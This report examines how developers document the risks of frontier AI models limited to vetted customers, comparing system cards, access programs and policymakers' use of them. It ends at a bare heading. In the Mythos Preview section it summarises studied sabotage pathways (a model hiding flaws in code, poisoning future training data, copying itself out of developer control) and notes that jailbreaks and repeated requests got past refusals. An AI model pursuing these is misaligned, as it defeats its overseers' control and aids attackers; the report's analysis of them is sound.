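# Public risk documentation for frontier AI models released only to vetted customers

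## What restricted deployment is and which documents describe a model's risks

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the public could not use. A system card is a developer's published account of one model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) put the length of this one at 244 pages. Developers normally issue a system card when they release a model to ordinary customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was the first one the company had published without a general commercial release.

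Anthropic held the model back largely because it was skilled at hacking. In tests, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so the company offered the model only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of this arrangement, lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organizations.

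Developers now release some of the most capable AI models only to customers they have vetted. Should they publish an account of such a model's dangers even though few readers will be able to use the model?

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, observed that many company safety policies concentrate on testing before a model reaches the public. It compared this to how carmakers and toymakers test their products, where the main risk falls on the buyer. With a model that can break into software, much of the risk falls on people who never bought it. Restricting who can buy the model lowers that risk, but what remains still falls on people who are not party to the sale.

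### Where the idea came from

Holding back a language model on safety grounds goes back at least to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only a small version because of possible misuse, then released larger versions in stages until the full model came out that November. The comparison came up again in 2026, when *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model*, a post on the personal blog kuber.studio, opened with GPT-2.

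OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and anyone could download and copy each version once it was out. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected customers and kept the model behind an interface it controls. Researchers have written about this second approach as "structured access", the name Toby Shevlane gave it in 2022. The developer keeps the model and lets people interact with it on set terms, which can differ between users and change later.

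Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, cite structured access as an academic idea that has shaped policy debate. They divide any access decision into which components of a model to share, what people may do with them, and which groups get them. They also criticize earlier research for focusing on public access and neglecting company staff, outside testers and governments, which are the groups that matter for restricted models.

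### Five degrees of access

Internal deployment is use of a model only inside the company that developed it. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the system card was published. Before giving staff access, it spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model.

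Outside testers are people from other organizations who get access to a model to evaluate it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several such groups, some of them governmental, to look for risks including cyberattack and loss of control. Testers' access varies widely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defense institute RUSI, distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access opens up everything, including the training data and the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which is far more than any customer sees.

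In a restricted deployment, a developer supplies a model only to selected outside customers, who use it for their own work. Project Glasswing is the clearest example. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the announcement and the system card appeared.

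Government-only supply means that a developer builds or adapts a model only for government agencies. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced models for agencies that work in classified environments. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. Anthropic stated that the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement did not include the results.

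General availability means that any ordinary customer can get access. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is one such model.

Developers do not always choose how tightly to restrict a model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the US government had suspended access to two Anthropic models for about three weeks on national security grounds. The order covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

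### How a trusted-access program works

A trusted-access program is a standing procedure for deciding which customers get a restricted model, or get a public one with fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the company's main scheme for security work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into that scheme. OpenAI's equivalent is now called Daybreak. The two follow much the same sequence of steps.

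The customer's administrator submits one application for the whole organization, describing what its security team does and how it would use the model. Anthropic offers three tiers. Defense Access is for everyday protective work such as malware analysis. Red Team Access is for professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access is for those who do the same to power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers.

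Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access further requires applicants to attest to background checks and tight control of their devices, and to provide evidence of competence, which for a testing firm can be a recognized accreditation. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Checks for biology access depend more on the applicant's institution. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, applicants for GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for life-sciences research, must show a clear public benefit, a named person accountable for safety, and strict limits on which staff can log in.

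Approval comes with conditions. Anthropic's customers may use the model only on their own organization's systems unless they get separate permission to serve clients. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference in every tier, and it caps Red Team Access at 75 people per organization and Specialized Access at 25. OpenAI likewise forbids customers to build Daybreak into products for others, and even organizations in the top tier need further approval to use its GPT-6 Cyber model.

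Monitoring continues for as long as the customer has access. Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, though some customers are exempt, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its restricted model as of late 2026. OpenAI leaves part of the monitoring to customers. The terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require organizations to report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

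Finally, the developer can take access away. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can suspend a biology customer without a refund, and it treats false statements in the application as a material breach of contract.

It is uncertain how much protection these restrictions give. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it combines them with other safeguards. Protection also depends on the size of the vetted group, which has grown quickly. Anthropic began in April 2026 with about fifty organizations and later added roughly 150 more in over fifteen countries. Since October, independent researchers with a paid subscription have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days.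 "Restricted" now describes both access for a few hand-picked institutions and something closer to a routine application process. Arguments against publishing a model's risks because it has few users are much weaker in the second case.

### Restricted models and permissive variants

Some restricted models have no public counterpart. Mythos Preview had none in April 2026, so outsiders had no model they could test to learn what it could do.

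A permissive variant is a version of a public model that refuses fewer sensitive requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one such variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable at cyber tasks. In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-5.5 wrote a working attack for a published software flaw only when the user was vetted. When asked to run the attack against a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

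Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement after Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted customers. Outside those sensitive areas, the two forms may perform almost equally. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

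A public document would add less where the restricted model has a public twin, because outsiders can test the twin themselves and its system card already contains much of the same information. They still lack an account of how the model behaves with its safeguards lowered and of how well the vetting works. When a model is restricted as a whole, outsiders rely on the developer's claims for nearly everything they know about it.

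People without access to a restricted model can still check some of its developer's claims. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the software developer Simon Willison looked for corroboration. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. He then traced one of the claimed discoveries, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, to a recent fix in that project's public records, and concluded that the caution was probably warranted. He could trace the flaw only because Anthropic had published enough detail about it.

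### Four kinds of document

Several documents can describe a model's risks, and they differ in author, audience and purpose.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, about one model or a pair of twins | Anyone | What can the model do, how did the developer test it, and what safeguards does it have? |
| Risk report | The developer, about its models taken together | Anyone, sometimes with passages removed | How much risk remains, and what reasoning leads to that conclusion? |
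| Safety framework | The developer, as a standing policy | Anyone | How will the company assess severe risks, and what will it do about them? |
| Regulator-only filing | The developer, under a law or a code of practice | A public authority | What are this model's risks, and how has the developer dealt with them? |

The Mythos Preview release involved the first three. Under the current version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports. When it releases a "significantly more capable" model, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the latest report's analysis. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic put part of this discussion in the system card and part in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate document of the same date about the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions. A framework does not necessarily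 determine who gets a model, and Anthropic stated that its policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview.

The main example of a filing that only regulators see is the Model Report, which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give to the EU AI Office. Governments also learn about models in ways that produce no public document. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared the practice to "a secret regulatory regime".

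### Whether a document exists, who reads it and how much it tells them

It is easy to treat "should there be public documentation?" as a single question when it contains three.

One question is whether a developer must produce a risk document at all. A developer that has to write down its tests and reasoning creates a record that a regulator or court can ask for later, even if nobody outside the company reads it at the time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the position that developers must provide evidence that the models they use internally are safe. It then proposes that this evidence cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

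Risk documents also differ in who may read them. The EU's Model Report goes to a regulator. A developer could show a full risk assessment only to its testers or to the customers it has vetted.

The amount of detail readers get can vary widely, even within a single public release. When Anthropic reported the flaws that Mythos Preview found, it described some of the repaired ones openly. For many that were still unrepaired, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can check that the company had written it by the time it published the hash.

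Whether to write a system card, what to include in it, and who should read it are separate questions, and an objection can apply to one without applying to the others. The worry that a card could teach attackers something is a reason to cut particular passages or limit the readership, but it doesn't weaken the case for writing the card. The complaint that 244 pages take too much work to produce is an objection to the length, and perhaps to requiring a card at all, but it has no bearing on who should read the result.

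## What developers have published about restricted models

Anthropic published system cards with Claude Mythos Preview and two later restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI launched some restricted models with a card, announced others without mentioning one, and in one case promised to publish a card later. When a restricted model has no card, the closest public account of its risks is usually the card for the ordinary model it came from. The usefulness of that card as a substitute depends on what the developer changed.

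### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a 244-page system card and a 59-page alignment risk update. Anthropic explained in the card that it wanted to document the model and learn about it while developing later models for general release. The card covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, cyberattack, and alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends. It also includes tests on child safety and political bias, which Anthropic put in an appendix because they mattered less for a model with so few users.

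Hacking skill was the main reason for the restriction, but the system card has only about seven pages on cybersecurity, compared with about 90 on alignment. Anthropic described the model's cyber abilities in more detail in a separate technical post, so anyone who read only the card would have missed some of the evidence on this risk.

The alignment risk update covers the narrower danger that a model writing much of a company's critical code could tamper with the company's systems or decisions. Anthropic examined six ways this could happen, including the model hiding flaws in code, corrupting training data for future models, and copying itself out of the company's control. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

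Anthropic left deliberate misuse and unintentional mistakes by the model out of this document. It also left out every risk pathway involving outside customers, because the model was not generally available. Anthropic withheld some passages from the public version because it thought they would help with misuse or reveal commercial secrets.

The decision to leave out customers is open to question, because the danger Anthropic described could arise at any powerful organization that relies heavily on AI, and its first partners included Apple and Microsoft. Anthropic's terms limited these partners to security work, which lowers the risk, but that work involves the code of very widely used software. The case for leaving out customers also grew weaker as Anthropic admitted more organizations.

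Anthropic corrected both documents within days. One correction to the risk update clarified that Anthropic's staff had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors training, not the whole system. This is a significantly weaker claim about the safeguard. Outsiders can see the change because Anthropic keeps a public list of corrections.

### One card for two versions of a model

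On June 9, 2026, Anthropic published a 319-page joint card for Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted customers could use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview, at less than half the price, and planned to open it to more customers through a broader trusted-access program.

Because the two versions are one model with different safeguards, most capability results apply to both. A joint card lets readers compare the versions directly, but only if each result is labeled correctly. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Such an error could lead readers to attribute the public version's behavior to the restricted version.

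Anthropic used the same format on September 1 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in a card of more than 200 pages. It reported that both models matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. For part of its argument from test results to overall risk, Anthropic referred readers to a separate, redacted risk report from August. That report explains how recent incidents during cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain about its models' behavior.

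Anthropic kept the pairing for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in late 2026. Its product page for Mythos 5.2 gives benchmark scores and data-retention terms. These are useful to buyers but do not replace a risk assessment.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity models

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for defensive security work, to a select group of users. Digit.fyi reported that OpenAI believed its existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, but that models made more permissive for cybersecurity needed tighter control.

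OpenAI had already published a card for the ordinary model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated March 5, describes it as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has one level above High, called Critical. It is unclear whether GPT-5.4-Cyber ever had its own card; the front page of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, where the company posts its cards, lists only eight recent documents.

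GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's announcement contains no risk assessment and does not mention a system card. The closest substitute was the April system card for GPT-5.5. At first, that card was a fair guide to GPT-5.5-Cyber's abilities, because OpenAI had trained the variant mainly to refuse less.

By June the gap in ability between GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.5 had grown. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* relays OpenAI's results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. OpenAI had kept the name GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the ordinary model's results now understated the restricted model's ability.

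OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6 on June 26, when only a small group of partners had access to the model, and another at general release on July 9. The restriction lasted only two weeks, so OpenAI would soon have needed a card anyway, but it had one ready on the first day of the restricted deployment.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber without a system card on August 10 to customers in Daybreak Red, its access tier for specialized security research. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it rated the model High but not Critical for cybersecurity and promised a system card "at a later date". Approved customers could therefore use the model before the public could read the full evidence for that rating.

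OpenAI published its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, with its own card on November 5 and linked the card from the top of the announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would have access at first. OpenAI rated the model Critical. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI's tests found that it could write working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model on which GPT-5.6-Cyber was based, was 166.

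It is hard to follow progress from one model to the next through announcements alone. In June, OpenAI reported an ExploitGym score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, it reported that the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on this test. But in November, it gave scores of 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. A footnote in the August announcement mentions a new internal version of ExploitGym, which probably explains the discrepancy. Scores from before and after that change probably cannot be compared.

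### GPT-Rosalind and models for governments

OpenAI's biology models allow a cleaner comparison because the company launched two of them within seven weeks. It announced the first GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives plenty of evidence that the model is useful. On one task, predicting how RNA sequences behave, the model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. The announcement gives no results from tests of dangerous capabilities and mentions no system card.

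The next version came with OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on June 3. The card is only about 2,500 words long, excluding tables. It describes six tests related to biological weapons, including fixing failed laboratory procedures and designing DNA sequences. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all of them except a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical risk as High, which is below Critical.

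OpenAI left out results from other fields because it considered the model's abilities there comparable to GPT-5.5's. It did assess cybersecurity and found the new model no more capable than GPT-5.5. It relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 for AI self-improvement, the risk that a model could speed up AI research, because it reasoned that extra training on biology would not affect that risk.

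The card is more open about how the safeguards differ. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse. Unlike with its flagship models, it does not use automated monitors to block dangerous answers as the model produces them. OpenAI did train the model to refuse requests that would help someone make a biological weapon, but the card has no figures on how reliably it does so, or on how often the company's after-the-fact monitoring catches misuse. Those figures would be the most useful ones for judging a model with fewer automatic barriers.

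Government customers also use GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for approved work such as biodefense, and the card describes how they get access. A model can therefore serve government agencies and still have a public card. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Claude Gov without any test results.

### When a public model's card is enough

Relying on one model's card to describe another's risks can be called inherited documentation. It saves repeated work and is sometimes accurate. For example, OpenAI (2026) says in its GPT-5.5 card that it generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

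A permissive variant would fail that test in the field where it refuses less, because its safeguards differ by design. The public model's card may still describe the variant's abilities well, but the risk of misuse also depends on which requests the variant accepts, who can send them, and whether the developer notices misuse. Removing refusals can therefore raise the risk even if the model's abilities stay the same.

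If a public model refuses part of a test, its score may understate what it can do. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, as Anthropic did for some of its work on Mythos Preview. Its results are a better guide to what a permissive variant can do than the public model's results, unless the developer has given the variant extra training in the dangerous field.

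Extra training can also affect a model's behavior outside the intended field. In the risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed "emergent misalignment" among its concerns. This occurs when training that encourages one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to different and possibly worse behavior elsewhere. Teaching a model to answer more biology questions differs from rewarding bad behavior, so OpenAI's decision to omit results from other fields may well have been reasonable. Still, a brief check of refusals in those fields would have given readers evidence instead of an assumption.

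### A worked example: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol and published enough figures to show which parts of Sol's documentation also apply to the variant. The overall capability rating applies to both, since OpenAI tested the variant separately and found that, like Sol, it was High but not Critical for cybersecurity.

The detailed results are less similar. In the July card, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber on tasks that included exploiting flaws. The variant beat Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter. On a harder test of building attacks, Sol did best under the standard step limit, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. These results suggest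 a modest shift toward attack, so the July card's reassuring conclusion may not fully apply to the variant.

The description of safeguards applies least well to the restricted model. OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced and potentially dangerous security work, such as bypassing a login system.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
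| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue (cyber filters removed) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around Sol had almost no effect on this test because the model itself still refused, but retraining it changed the results greatly. For the July card, OpenAI had spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get a model to drop its refusals. That search is of little use for assessing GPT-5.6-Cyber, because its users rarely need a jailbreak for such requests.

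By a rough calculation, vetting and monitoring would have to keep out more than 98% of malicious requests of this type for GPT-5.6-Cyber to complete no more of them than Sol, the public model. If members of the public sent Sol 1,000 such requests, it would complete 15 at a rate of 1.5%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, at a rate of 95%, would complete that many after only 16 requests. Real attackers would rephrase their requests and try jailbreaks, so the true figure could be quite different. But the variant's safety clearly depends on the access program, which a developer has little reason to examine in a card for the public model.

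OpenAI's August announcement fills part of this gap. It lists identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and, from September, mandatory hardware security keys for individual accounts. OpenAI also acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment. It did not report how well the checks and monitoring work, or give results from alignment tests of the variant. A short addendum to Sol's card could have covered both without repeating the rest of the card. OpenAI has since used that format for GPT-Rosalind-6.

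### Public models can have gaps too

Even widely available models may lack complete risk documentation. In March, gentic.news' *Safety Gap* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a LessWrong forum post, reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card or published safety evaluations. It described this as part of a pattern with Pro models. The source is weak, but the concern is reasonable because a Pro model can be more capable than the ordinary version even if its safeguards are identical. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that it expected GPT-5.5 Pro to do better on some biology tests because it uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer.

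Readers can tell little from the family names of GPT-5.4 Pro and the cyber variants about whether an existing card covers the version in use. The doubt is about capability for GPT-5.4 Pro and mostly about safeguards for the cyber variants. The table below compares what developers published about each restricted model and when.

| Restricted model | Announced | Who had access | Risk document | Gap or complication |
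|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | 2025 | US national security agencies | None in the announcement | No test results given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | About 50 organizations at first | Card (244 pages) and risk update (59 pages), same day | Risk update omits customers' use |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Select group of defenders | Own card unclear; public model's card from March | Variant refuses less |
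| GPT-Rosalind | April 16, 2026 | Qualified US businesses | None mentioned at launch | No dangerous-capability results at launch |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7, 2026 | Critical-infrastructure defenders | None mentioned at launch; public model's card from April | Variant more capable by June |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 3, 2026 | Approved researchers and government partners | Own card, about 2,500 words | No results outside biology or figures on refusals |
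| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Vetted customers | Joint card with Fable 5 (319 pages), same day | Some figures first named the wrong version |
| GPT-5.6 preview | June 26, 2026 | Small group of partners | Own card, same day | Restricted for only two weeks |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10, 2026 | Daybreak Red customers | Card promised for later | No alignment results at launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Vetted customers | Joint card with Fable 5.1 (over 200 pages) | Part of the reasoning is in the August risk report |
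| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5, 2026 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Own card, same day | Launch figures come from OpenAI's own tests |

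## What public documentation tells policymakers

A late or missing system card does harm only if someone outside the company would have used it. Vetted customers can try a restricted model for themselves. Most of the officials who have to prepare for such models cannot. The argument for publishing for their sake has four premises:

1. A restricted model shows what other developers will soon be able to build.
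2. Officials can do something useful with that warning.
3. Many of the people who must act get no confidential briefing.
4. The document is reliable enough to act on.

The argument depends on all four. Nearly all the evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview and concerns hacking, so it applies less well to biology models such as GPT-Rosalind.

### How soon other models caught up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested many advanced models on the same simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and all 32 in three of its ten attempts. No earlier model had completed all 32, and the next best, Claude Opus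 4.6, averaged 16.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Claude Mythos, also finishing the exercise in three of ten attempts. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that keeps improving its general models will develop models with similar hacking skill, even if it doesn't intend to.

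Mythos Preview had a small lead over GPT-5.5. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed its exercise in six of ten attempts. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. But the lead did not last. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed AISI's exercise, and SC Media reported that GPT-5.6 had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known browser flaws.

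Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter more for defenders. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a July estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that this estimate did not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, because that model had made an unusually large jump.

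UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 of the 32 steps and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on a target, which the leading models did for about half of the flaws.

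Moonshot announced its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and released the weights in November, five months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive abilities before publishing the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model still matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. Since Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, roughly Mythos Preview's level of ability became downloadable about seven months after the April system card.

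The first premise therefore held in this case. The card gave a few weeks' warning of a comparable closed model and about seven months' warning of a comparable open one. This is a single case, and the next gap could be longer or shorter.

A permissive variant that is no more capable than its public counterpart shows what a model will do without refusals, which is close to what an attacker gets from an open-weight model. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI only had to repeat the request a few times to get past the refusals. Such a variant reveals little about how frontier capabilities will develop.

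Some critics think the warning came too late. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had showcased. If these models could already do this in April, attackers had the ability before the card appeared. But recognizing a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large body of code, and turning it into a working attack is a further step. Drew Dennison, technology chief of the security company Semgrep, had seen an open model beat Anthropic's coding tool on one detection test, but he told SC Media in July that open models had not caught up with Mythos on the abilities that mattered most.

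### What officials did after April 2026

Finance officials reacted within days. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview dominated discussion at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called in the heads of several large Wall Street banks. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, who also chairs an international body of financial regulators called the Financial Stability Board, said regulators would have to assess the threat quickly.

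Policymakers were alarmed by Mythos but did not yet know much about it. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) described "far more questions than answers". In remarks carried by The American Bazaar, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared Mythos with the Strait of Hormuz, then a focus of conflict with Iran. He said everyone knows where the strait is and how large it is, whereas Mythos was an "unknown, unknown".

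Anthropic's system card had been public for more than a week by then, though perhaps few officials had read it. They couldn't have learned from it how exposed their own banks were, which was their most pressing question. To judge that, a finance ministry also needs to know the state of the software that the model might attack, and a system card describes only the model.

On April 22, an industry group convened by the Bank of England concluded that the banking sector was "prepared", Bloomberg reported in *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). About three weeks later, in mid-May, the finance ministry, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to plan for the new models. They said current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

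The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that progress in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). The committee wanted firms to find and repair flaws faster and to manage the risks from their technology suppliers.

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action the same week. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. On that reading, restricting a model delays the spread of these abilities, and a public warning helps more people use the delay to prepare.

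Legislators mostly asked questions. A member of the House of Lords cited IMF warnings of systemic risk and asked what the government was doing. In *Financial Services*, Livermore (2026) answered for the finance ministry on June 4 and pointed to the joint statement. On June 25 the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre.

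The Bank's answer shows in unusual detail what a regulator relied on. In a letter of July 9, Bailey (2026) cited AISI's published test of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's public count of 23,019 possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software. He also described direct contact with AI companies, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, but did not cite the system card. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also relied on an AISI test when he called Mythos the most capable hacking model AISI had evaluated, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

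There is good evidence that officials used public information about a restricted model, but very little that they used its system card. Some may have learned of the card's contents indirectly. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS drew on Anthropic's assessments and outside tests, and advised policymakers to treat the model as an urgent national security risk. The card was probably a minor source for officials who had their own testers and direct contact with Anthropic.

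The warnings may also have made little practical difference, since much of the resulting advice would have been sound in any year. AISI, for example, recommended regular updates, tight access controls and good logs. Preparation also carries risks. The Financial Policy Committee warned that a rush of software repairs could cause errors and outages across connected firms.

But the Bank also began to consider measures well beyond routine security, including the ability to rebuild a firm's systems from bare hardware in an isolated environment and a stand-in facility that could keep a minimum service running. Bailey wanted cyber stress tests to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once. Such projects need a long lead time, so seven months' notice is far more useful for them than for a software update.

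### Who had no confidential briefing

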